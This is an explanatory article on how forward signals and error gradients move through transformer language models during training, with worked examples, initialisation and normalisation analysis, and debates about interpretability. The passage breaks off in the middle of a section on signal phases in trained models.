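# How signals flow through large language models as they are trained, why this is poorly understood, and how it compares with the brain

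## What are the nodes, weights and signals, and what happens in one training step?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The model contains an artificial neural network, a very large collection of simple arithmetic units, each of which combines many numbers into one and passes it on. The strengths of the connections between these units start as random numbers, and a training procedure adjusts them a little at a time while the model processes trillions of words of text.

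During training, numbers that encode the text flow forward through the network from the input to a prediction. Error signals then flow backward from the prediction and determine how each connection changes. The arithmetic is short enough that *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python. "Everything else is just efficiency," he remarked. Researchers can record every number in a model, but they still cannot say in general why a given unit came to do what it does, or predict what a training run will produce. Artificial units began as rough imitations of brain cells, so many people look to neuroscience for help, though opinions differ on how similar the two are.

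### From text to next-token scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture in *Speech and Language Processing*. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector (an ordered list of numbers), called its embedding. The model starts by looking up the embedding of each token in the text, which gives it one vector for each position.

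This vector is the start of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers until one of them subtracts it.

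Two sorts of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head computes three shorter vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head compares the query there with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*. The comparison is a dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. A function named softmax turns the resulting match scores into positive shares that sum to 1, and the head mixes the value vectors in those proportions:

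share of position j = softmax( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d )

vector added to the stream at i = W × (sum over j of share × vⱼ)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and *W* is the head's output matrix, a table of weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two lines are separable. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while values and the output matrix determine what the head copies and in what form. A position never draws on later tokens, because the model has to predict them.

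The other kind is the feed-forward layer, which contains the nodes. It performs the same calculation on the stream at each position, without moving information between positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final stream vector by one more table of weights, the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. According to Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the vector encodes little more than which token is present at the first layer, but by the last layer this single multiplication is enough to read off the prediction. Elhage and colleagues also work out that a model with no layers in between could only use the current token to predict the next one, so the best it could do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

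### One node, plain and gated

A node is one unit in a feed-forward layer. Researchers usually say "neuron" for the same thing, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define it as a unit whose output is a single number. In the older, plain design, a node has one input weight for each number in the stream vector. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero:

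z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

a = max(0, z)

The number *a* is the node's activation. The node also has a list of output weights, one for each number in the stream vector, and the layer adds *a* times this list to the stream. The input weights and the output weights each define a direction. When the stream vector points far enough along the input direction, the node pushes it along the output direction. Without the bend at zero, a feed-forward layer would amount to a single matrix multiplication, however many nodes it had.

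Most current models use a gated node, which has two lists of input weights. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several versions, and *Prox* (2026) names one of them, SwiGLU, as the most widely adopted, with the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models as examples. Written for one node, the formula is

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and the layer again adds *a* times the output weights to the stream. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. It is close to *z* for large positive *z* and close to zero for large negative *z*, with a shallow dip to about −0.28 in between.

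The second factor can be positive or negative, so a gated node can either add its output direction to the stream or subtract it, whereas a ReLU node can only add. For example, if the gate sum is 0.9, Swish gives 0.64, and if the other sum is −1, the activation is −0.64 and the node subtracts. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, therefore describe each gated node by three weight vectors. For their inspection tool *GLUScope* (2026), they sort a node's behaviour into four cases, one for each combination of signs in the two sums. Anyone who looks only at large positive activations will miss part of what a gated node does.

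Shazeer showed by experiment that gating helps but did not explain why, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." A gated node has three lists of weights and a plain one has two, so he cut the gated models from 3,072 nodes per layer to 2,048 to keep the number of weights equal. After 524,288 training steps, the ReLU model had an error of 1.677 on text it had not trained on, and the SwiGLU model had an error of 1.636. This gap was well outside the chance variation he found by repeating shorter runs.

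### One training step by hand

The smallest useful example is a network with one ReLU node, three inputs and one output weight. The inputs are (1, −2, 0.5), the input weights are (0.4, −0.1, 0.6) and the output weight is 0.5. The right answer, or target, is 1.

The forward pass computes the prediction:

z = (0.4 × 1) + (−0.1 × −2) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.9

a = max(0, 0.9) = 0.9

prediction = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

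The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the prediction is. If we use half the squared error, the loss is ½ × (0.45 − 1)² = 0.151.

The backward pass, also called backpropagation, then finds the gradient of every weight, which is how much the loss would change for a small change in that weight. It uses the chain rule of calculus, by which the rates of change multiply when one quantity affects a second and the second affects a third. So the calculation starts at the loss and works backward.

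- A small rise in the prediction changes the loss at a rate of 0.45 − 1 = −0.55. The minus sign means that a higher prediction would lower the loss.
- The prediction is the output weight times the activation. The gradient on the output weight is therefore −0.55 × 0.9 = −0.495, and the gradient on the activation is −0.55 × 0.5 = −0.275.
- ReLU has a slope of 1 wherever its input is positive, so −0.275 passes through it unchanged.
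- Each input weight multiplies one input, so its gradient is −0.275 times that input. This gives (−0.275, 0.55, −0.1375).

Last, the optimiser changes the weights. The simplest rule, gradient descent, subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small constant, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1:

| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input weight | 0.4 | −0.275 | 0.4275 |
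| Second input weight | −0.1 | 0.55 | −0.155 |
| Third input weight | 0.6 | −0.1375 | 0.6138 |
| Output weight | 0.5 | −0.495 | 0.5495 |

Running the forward pass again with the new weights gives a prediction of about 0.574 and a loss of about 0.091, so one step has cut the loss on this example by about 40 percent.

At every stage, the backward pass reused numbers from the forward pass (the activation, the inputs, the output weight), so training software has to keep them. The tutorial *MicroGPT Visualized* rebuilds Karpathy's program piece by piece. The program records how each operation produced its result, then applies the chain rule automatically by working backward through the record. One pass through the record gives the gradients of all the weights. The naive alternative, changing each weight slightly and rerunning the model to measure the effect, would take as many forward passes as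 there are weights.

When a ReLU node outputs 0 for a piece of text, training on that text doesn't change the node's weights. If we reverse the signs of the example's inputs, to (−1, 2, −0.5), the weighted sum becomes −0.9. ReLU then outputs 0 and its slope is 0, so all four gradients are 0. The prediction is now 0, which is further from the target than before, but training on this example changes nothing in the network.

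Large models rarely use plain gradient descent. The usual optimiser is Adam or a close variant, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients *g* and one of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − learning rate × m / √s

The full rule also corrects both averages during the first steps, when they have little history, and adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. The *MicroGPT Visualized* glossary says Adam gives each parameter "its own effective learning rate". On the first step, the corrected ratio is 1 or −1. Adam with a learning rate of 0.1 would therefore move all four weights in the table by 0.1, although the largest gradient on an input weight is four times the smallest. The prediction would jump to 0.75. The backward pass computes only the gradients, and a large gradient does not necessarily mean a large change in the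 weight.

### The same step in a real model

For a language model, the target at each position in a text is the token that comes next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and one of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The code in *Training and Results*, a chapter of the same tutorial, averages this loss over all positions in a text before it starts the backward pass. At the output scores, the error signal is the prediction minus the target, as with the −0.55 above. For the correct token this is the model's probability minus 1, and for every other token it is the model's probability.

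Few developers publish enough to fill in the other numbers. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives enough detail for six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and their code and data are also published. The figures below are for the largest of those that use all their weights on every token, and they cover pre-training, the first and longest stage.

| | Worked example | K2-Horizon 32B |
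|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 | 34.8 billion |
| Layers | 1 | 64 |
| Nodes | 1 | 1.7 million (26,624 per layer) |
| Numbers each node reads | 3 | 5,120 |
| Outputs | 1 | 250,624 token scores |
| Predictions behind each update | 1 | 19.9 million |
| Updates | 1 | 1.1 million |

Published layer counts such as this one treat an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it as a single layer. The training run covered about 21.9 trillion tokens, which is the number of updates multiplied by the number of predictions per update. Each node is gated and has three lists of 5,120 weights. Together, the nodes hold about 26 billion weights, three-quarters of the model's total. The attention heads hold about 6 billion, and the embedding and unembedding tables hold the rest.

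The model makes all those predictions with the same weights, applying each node's one set of weights at every position of every text. One step of this run covers 8,192 positions in each of 2,432 stretches of text, which produces roughly 34 trillion activations across all the nodes. The gradient on a weight is an average over all these positions. A recipe, a court ruling and a page of computer code may each produce a different gradient for the same weight, and the step changes the weight according to their combined effect. Through attention, each position also supplies information to later positions, so errors made there flow back to it as well.

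The biggest models use a mixture of experts. Their feed-forward layers consist of many separate blocks of nodes, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. All texts still share one set of weights, but each token uses only a fraction of them. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion weights and uses about 24 billion per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its Pro model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token. Kimi K3, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists as the largest model with downloadable weights in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers and uses 104 billion per token.

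A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment in training. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints across its six models, and the open models in *Olmo 3* (2025), which trained on 5.5 to 5.9 trillion tokens, also have public checkpoints. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction in its activations. For example, one feature could be that a passage is in French. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as heads and nodes, that together carry out an identifiable computation.

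Ablation means removing or silencing a component to see how the model performs without it. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert nodes' activations in every forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

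## If every number can be recorded, what is it that nobody understands?

Anyone who has a language model's weights can look up every multiplication behind a given output. Training is determined by the architecture, the data, the loss and the rule for updating the weights, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Developers specify all four, so they have the exact equations and don't need to infer them from observation, as a biologist must with a living cell. Developers can also record every weight, activation and gradient during training. According to Simon and colleagues, the obstacle to a theory is "complexity" and not "opacity". The change to each weight depends nonlinearly on the values of billions of others, and settings such as the learning rate alter the course of training in subtle ways. Developers can read any single training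 text, but nobody has a simple description of the patterns in all of them together.

In practice, researchers have less complete access than this suggests. Storing the node activations from a single training step of K2-Horizon 32B at two bytes each would take 68 terabytes, and storing those from the whole run would take about 75 million terabytes. Researchers save checkpoints instead and recompute what they need. Outsiders can rarely look inside the leading commercial models. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra said that even companies that allow some access rarely share checkpoints, and that the chance to compare several training runs of a large model is rarer still.

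Better access would help but would not be enough. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that people know the hardware, the algorithm and the training objective, but still fail to predict many of the capabilities that emerge.

### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose to judge understanding of training by what it lets people do. They describe three abilities, each harder than the one before:

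- **Predict:** forecast a property of the model before training ends, and ideally before it starts.
- **Intervene:** notice during training that the model is heading somewhere undesirable, and redirect it.
- **Design:** choose a property in advance and construct a training procedure that reliably produces it.

Prediction works best for the loss, which falls along a smooth curve as models grow. Researchers call this curve a scaling law, and a simple version is

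loss ≈ E + A / Nᵅ

where *N* is the number of weights. *E* is the part of the loss that remains however large the model gets. Developers find *E*, *A* and *α* by training several small models and fitting the curve to their results, then extend the curve to the model they want to build. If *α* were 0.3, for example, a model with ten times as many weights would halve the part of the loss above *E*. Similar curves hold for the amount of data and computing power. Biderman and colleagues report that AI companies use such forecasts to plan training runs and to catch runs that are going wrong.

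These forecasts don't explain much. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet derive the value of *α* from first principles across realistic settings, so developers have to measure it. Biderman and colleagues accept that a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining what drives the result, so they treat the three abilities as necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding.

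The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, and a smooth average can hide a sudden gain in one particular skill. Researchers have extended forecasts to some benchmark scores, but much of what people want to know about a model still can't be predicted. For example, even when the training texts and their order are fixed, nobody can reliably predict, without training a large model, which passages it will be able to repeat word for word. Biderman and other collaborators tried in 2023, using smaller models and early checkpoints of the large model. The checkpoints gave better forecasts than the smaller models, but neither was good enough. How often and how recently a passage appeared in training both matter, but they don't fully determine whether the model can repeat it. Models seem to absorb text most readily 10 to 20 percent of the way through training, although they have more unused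 capacity before that.

Intervening in training has worked in some small experiments. In one, researchers changed the point at which a model developed an internal structure for syntax, and confirmed that this structure led to a later jump in its grammatical ability. Designing a model's behaviour through training is further off. Biderman and colleagues report that no current training method can make an image generator show women in each profession as often as women hold that job in US labour statistics. Matching the share of women in the training data to that target doesn't achieve it. Developers tend to patch the finished product instead. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts.

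### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete recordings and unlimited experiments would be enough to work out how a system operates. They used a machine whose design people already knew, the processor of an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches), and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. The simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours, then applied the standard analyses of neuroscience.

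Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores on the chip). The adding unit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A good analysis should have recovered at least part of this hierarchy.

The lesion experiment, which corresponds to ablation in a neural network, removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. The transistors perform simple functions such as addition, and none is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call any of the 385 a "Donkey Kong transistor".

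Tuning curves were misleading in a different way. A tuning curve shows how strongly a brain cell responds as some property of the stimulus varies. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a response, and plotted these responses against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

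The analyses of connectivity were partly correct. One used the full wiring diagram to sort transistors into types, and some of these matched real roles, such as holding a stored value. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not show how the chip processes an instruction. Another analysis, Granger causality, tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the part that holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers for *Pitfall*, and for *Donkey Kong* it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

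Jonas and Kording also looked for patterns across all 3,510 transistors at once. Some of the patterns they found closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and the read-write signal are real parts of the design, but finding them did little to explain how the chip computes.

The study had several problems that more recordings of the same kind would not have fixed. Each game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so the data never isolated one of them. The lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. The search for patterns across all transistors used a linear model of their signals, which describes switches poorly, and did not account for a hierarchy of parts. Jonas and Kording remark that testing a proposed structure would be fairly easy if they had a way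 to come up with the right one.

They also warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains, and the same caution applies to language models. A small team of engineers laid out the chip in separate modules, but training doesn't have to produce anything so tidy. Researchers can, however, choose a model's inputs to isolate one skill and retrain it under different conditions. Retraining helps because the finished network can mislead them, much as the chip can. In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra described image classifiers in which some nodes respond strongly only to one class of picture, such as cats. These nodes look essential for recognising cats, but when researchers prevented such nodes from forming during training, the classifiers got better.

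### Is the recipe enough?

Kording later argued, with the AI researcher Timothy Lillicrap, that people may be looking for understanding in the wrong place. Their paper, *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), starts from the fact that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand this code well enough to teach it to students and adapt it to new problems. Yet Lillicrap and Kording admit that neither they nor anyone they know can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

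Lillicrap and Kording think that recording every number in a trained network doesn't explain it because understanding requires a compact description, and the network may not have one. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. Knowledge of the everyday world is probably even harder to compress. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. No short rule generates these facts, so a network that reproduces them has to store them somewhere in its weights. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, people should try to understand the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, which are compact, and accept that the rest comes from the data.

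This argument is stronger against a complete description of a model than against a partial one. A telephone directory is hard to compress too, but one sentence can explain how to look up a number. A language model could likewise store millions of unrelated facts and retrieve them by a fairly simple mechanism. Lillicrap and Kording themselves leave open the possibility that someone will find a useful intermediate language for describing trained networks.

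A bigger problem is that the recipe doesn't describe any particular trained model. The 200 lines of *microgpt* are the same whether the training text consists of recipes or court rulings. Even the recipe and the data together don't determine the model, because the random numbers at the start of training also affect the result. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained identically except for these numbers fall into distinct groups, with different internal mechanisms and different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Someone who wants to know how one of these models will behave has to examine the model itself, or at least the training run that produced it.

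### The case against a useful theory

Some researchers doubt that a useful theory is possible, partly because of the lack of success so far. Even Simon and colleagues, who are optimists, acknowledge that theory plays little role in everyday practice after decades of work. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the study of model internals as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework. Simon and colleagues reply that today's networks are recent, that experiments on them are easy to run, and that most sciences took decades to develop. Those are mostly reasons for patience. The partial theories that already work are better evidence for their view. For example, one lets developers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one.

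A more precise objection comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that, on its own, produces the same output as the whole network. Trying every set is impractical, since even 300 nodes form about 10⁹⁰ sets. The paper shows that the problem is NP-hard, even for someone who can observe and change everything in the network. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, no method can solve every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

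The proof turns another hard problem into a network. Imagine a group of people, some of whom are friends, and the task of finding *k* people who are all friends with one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a four-layer network with one node for each person, one for each friendship and two more. They set the weights so that the network contains a sufficient circuit of

k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2

nodes exactly when such a group of friends exists. For three mutual friends, that is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 nodes. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also be a fast method for finding the friends, which is impossible unless P = NP. Settling for an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty. Under the same assumption, no fast method can guarantee to get as close to the minimum as one likes, or to stay within a fixed number of nodes of it.

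These worst-case results cover every possible network of this type, including ones built to be hard to analyze, and training may produce easier ones. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that practical methods will need to use extra knowledge about a network's structure. Another option is to solve an easier problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) describes a fast method for finding a circuit that reproduces the network's output on one input and contains at least one node whose removal would break the circuit. However, the circuit may also contain many nodes that contribute nothing, and it may fail on other inputs.

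The theorems also concern only the search for circuits. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and Simon and colleagues hope for a theory of training that similarly predicts overall quantities. Biderman and colleagues point to thermodynamics and genetics as successful theories of highly random processes. Lillicrap and Kording had already questioned the comparison with a gas when neuroscientists applied it to the brain. They wrote that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of its whole history. The nodes of a trained network aren't interchangeable either. A theory of overall quantities could therefore predict the loss well and still not explain why a model answers a particular question wrongly. Simon and colleagues largely accept this, and expect their kind of theory to be too low-level to deal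 with meaning on its own.

Another objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think that people working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand themselves. The objection is about who will find a theory, and it depends on there being one to find.

### Four separate questions

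Part of the disagreement arises because "understanding" covers several different questions. Suppose a node in a language model activates on French text. Researchers could ask about:

- **Signal size:** How large are the numbers that reach the node and the error signals that come back to it, and what keeps them from fading or exploding across dozens of layers?
- **Weight change:** How does an error in the model's prediction turn into a change in this node's weights?
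- **Node function:** What exactly does the node respond to, and how does its output affect later layers and the prediction?
- **Formation of function:** Why did this node come to respond to French, and at what point in training?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Ablating the node may show what role it plays in the finished model, but not how it got that role. Even an exact record of a million weight changes would not by itself explain why this node came to respond to French and its neighbour to something else.

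## What keeps signals from fading or exploding on their way through many layers?

In K2-Horizon 32B, a signal passes through 64 layers on its way to a prediction, and the error signal passes back through the same 64. If each layer makes a signal slightly larger or smaller, the changes multiply:

| Factor per layer | Size after 100 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 14,000 |

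Later layers receive almost nothing that depends on the text when activations fade, and fading gradients leave the early layers with little to learn from. If either activations or gradients explode, the weight updates become erratic and training can fail.

### How large the first weights should be

Training starts from random weights, and developers choose their typical size. A short calculation gives the right size. A node that reads *n* numbers computes a sum *z* of *n* products, each an input *x* times its weight.

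Suppose the weights are independent random numbers with an average of zero and a variance of *v*. The variance is the average square of a weight, so a typical weight has size √v. Squaring the sum gives products of pairs of weights. Products of two different weights are positive as often as negative, so they average out to zero, and only the *n* squared terms remain:

average of z² = n × v × average of x²

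The average square stays the same from one layer to the next if *v* is 1/*n*, which makes a typical weight 1/√*n*. Each node in K2-Horizon 32B takes 5,120 inputs, so this rule gives weights of about 0.014. With weights of about 1, the sums would be 72 times as large as the inputs, and ten such layers would multiply the signal by more than 10¹⁸.

ReLU sets the negative half of the sums to zero, which halves their average square. Doubling the variance of the weights to 2/*n* makes up for this. Giorlandino and Goldt's *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (2025) credits the 1/*n* scaling to a 2015 paper by Kaiming He and colleagues.

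The same argument applies to the error signal. The gradient on an input is a weighted sum over all the nodes that receive that input, so the number of nodes replaces *n*. If a layer has as many nodes as inputs, the same weight variance keeps both signals level. The feed-forward layers of K2-Horizon 32B have 26,624 nodes and 5,120 inputs, so no single variance keeps both exactly level.

Even when their size stays constant, signals can lose information by becoming alike. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction: it is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are unrelated. A very wide layer of random ReLU nodes changes a similarity of ρ to

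(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)) / π

Two unrelated inputs have a similarity of 0.32 after one such layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. ReLU outputs are never negative, so any two output vectors point partly the same way. A deep enough stack of these layers turns all inputs into nearly the same vector.

### Residual connections and normalisation

A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. In a transformer, these additions form the residual stream. Residual connections help the backward pass because the slope of *x* + *f*(*x*) is 1 plus the slope of *f*. If every layer had a slope of 0.1, 64 layers without residual connections would divide the error signal by 10⁶⁴. With them, each layer would multiply the signal by 1.1, so it would grow about 450-fold.

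In a real model, each layer has a matrix of slopes, and the residual connection adds the identity matrix to it. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, explain that this keeps the gradient from vanishing even when the layers' own slopes are small. Explosion then becomes the main danger. But Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, report that after 1,000 training steps gradients shrank exponentially towards the early layers, though less so in wider models. They used a single random seed for all their models, so this result needs repeating.

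Normalisation counters exploding signals by rescaling the vector at each position to a standard size. The usual version, layer normalisation, subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts.

Without normalisation, a layer with weights of the size derived above would add a vector about as large as the stream. Each addition would double the stream's average square, so 64 additions would multiply it by about 2 × 10¹⁹. If every layer instead reads a normalised copy of the stream, its output stays roughly the same size however large the stream is. If the stream's average square starts at 1 and each of 64 additions raises it by 1, it ends at 65. The stream's size is the square root of that, so it becomes only about eight times as large as it was.

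Developers have tried three positions for the normalisation step *N*:

Post-LN: x ← N(x + f(x))

Pre-LN: x ← x + f(N(x))

Peri-LN: x ← x + N(f(N(x)))

Early transformers used Post-LN, which normalises the whole stream after every addition. This keeps activations in range but weakens the error signal travelling back along the direct path. If the stream and the layer's output are equally large and unrelated, their sum is √2 times as large as either, and normalisation divides it by √2. The signal on the direct path therefore loses about 29 percent of its strength at every addition, and less than a billionth of it remains after 64 additions. Post-LN models need a carefully planned learning-rate schedule to train stably.

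Pre-LN, which later became standard, leaves the direct path untouched but lets the stream grow. Kan and colleagues analysed how far it can grow in a trained model as well as at the start of training. They found no limit for Pre-LN unless training uses weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. Even with weight decay, their upper bound on the stream's size rises exponentially with the number of layers. The stream in their largest Pre-LN model, which has 1.5 billion weights, grew more slowly than this worst case.

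Peri-LN also normalises each layer's output before adding it to the stream. This limits the size of each addition, so the stream can grow at most in proportion to the number of layers. It also helps gradients, because the normalisation cancels any change in the overall size of a layer's output. According to Kan and colleagues, Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models use this arrangement.

Kan and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model five times with each arrangement. With Pre-LN, one of five runs diverged with weight decay and three of five without it. No Peri-LN runs diverged, with or without weight decay. All five runs that used weight decay but no normalisation diverged. Five runs are too few to estimate failure rates precisely, but the settings had been tuned for Pre-LN, which put Peri-LN at a disadvantage.

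In a longer run of this small model, which has 124 million weights, training with Pre-LN was so unstable that the loss ended at 5.43, compared with 3.12 for Peri-LN. Peri-LN did not lower the loss in two larger models. At 1.5 billion weights, the loss was 2.89 with Peri-LN and 2.88 with Pre-LN. When Kan and colleagues also multiplied each layer's output by 0.1 before adding it to the stream, the Peri-LN loss fell to 2.87. This combination had the lowest loss at all three model sizes they tried.

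### Two ways attention can fail

Normalisation controls the size of each token's vector, but attention can still make the vectors alike. At the start of training, the query and key weights are random, so the match scores between tokens are random too. If four tokens have scores of 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, softmax gives them shares of 27.6, 24.9, 24.9 and 22.6 percent, and the attention head returns nearly the plain average of their value vectors. If the weights are larger and the scores are 10, 0, 0 and −10, the highest-scoring token gets 99.99 percent.

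Attention is harmful when it is either too even or too concentrated. When it is almost uniform, every position receives nearly the same average, and after several layers all the token vectors point in the same direction. Researchers call this rank collapse. When attention is too concentrated, each position draws on only a few tokens, which depend on the random starting weights. This makes training unstable and is called entropy collapse, because entropy measures how evenly attention is spread.

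Giorlandino and Goldt, who presented their work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, found where one problem gives way to the other. For a text of *T* tokens, they write the standard deviation of the match scores as

β × √(ln T)

where β depends on the size of the query and key weights. The logarithm appears because a longer text gives more chances of an unusually high score. The highest of *T* random scores contributes about T^(√2 β) to the softmax total, while all the scores together contribute about T^(1 + β²/2). The share of the highest-scoring token is therefore roughly

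T^(−(1 − β/√2)²)

When β is below √2 (about 1.41), this share shrinks as the text gets longer. Above that value, a few tokens keep a substantial share of the attention however long the text is. At β = 1.8, for example, the theory predicts that attention is about as concentrated as if five tokens shared it equally.

The critical value of 1.41 holds for normalised token vectors that are unrelated, as they are in the first layer. It rises as the vectors become more alike, so in a Post-LN model the first layer's value is the limit for the whole network.

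Below the limit, the strength of the residual connection matters. Giorlandino and Goldt multiply the stream by a number *r* before adding the attention output to it. With value weights of standard size, one attention layer changes the average similarity between tokens from ρ to

ρ(1 + r²) / (ρ + r²)

Starting from a similarity of 0.1, one layer raises it to 1 if there is no residual connection, to 0.18 if *r* is 1, and to 0.12 if *r* is 2. The increases compound over many layers, so deeper networks need a larger *r*. Combining this calculation with the one for feed-forward layers gives three regimes:

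- **Entropy collapse:** β is above the critical value. No residual strength prevents it.
- **Rank collapse:** β is below the critical value, but *r* is too small for the number of layers.
- **Trainable:** β is below the critical value and *r* is large enough.

To test this, they trained models on simple short stories. The models were similar to BERT, an early language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. With a common default for the starting weights, which gave a β of about 0.02, 60-layer models trained successfully when *r* was 1.5 or 2 but failed when it was 1, the usual value. Models with a β of 1.8 failed at all three values of *r*. These models had only 12 layers, too few for rank collapse to be the cause. The formulas also closely predicted how token similarity rose from layer to layer in untrained models, averaged over ten random starts and ten texts.

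For long texts in the trainable regime, the theory predicts gradients close to zero on the query and key weights. If they stayed that small, attention would never learn which tokens to focus on. But Giorlandino and Goldt point out that the token embeddings still receive a gradient through the residual connections. The first updates to the embeddings break the symmetry that the calculation assumes, so the prediction no longer holds.

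For chatbots the theory is only approximate, because their tokens cannot attend to later ones. Early tokens have few others to average over and do not follow the formulas, but tokens late in a long text follow them quite well. The theory is also exact only for infinitely long texts, and finite texts begin to depart from it at about half the critical β. Entropy collapse does not always make training fail, and a lower learning rate partly relieved it in one-layer models.

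Giorlandino and Goldt also tried subtracting the average value vector from the attention output, which removes the part that all tokens share. In early experiments, 30-layer models with this change trained successfully in conditions where ordinary ones did not.

### Drift before training, contraction after it

Calculations with random weights cannot show what signals do in a trained model. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured signals in both trained and untrained models, using two numbers to describe a document's token vectors at each layer.

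To compute them, they took the average of the document's token vectors and its offset δ from the average over all the other documents. They also measured how much the document's tokens vary around their own average. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the independent directions, then

u = |δ|² / √(λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

d_C = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

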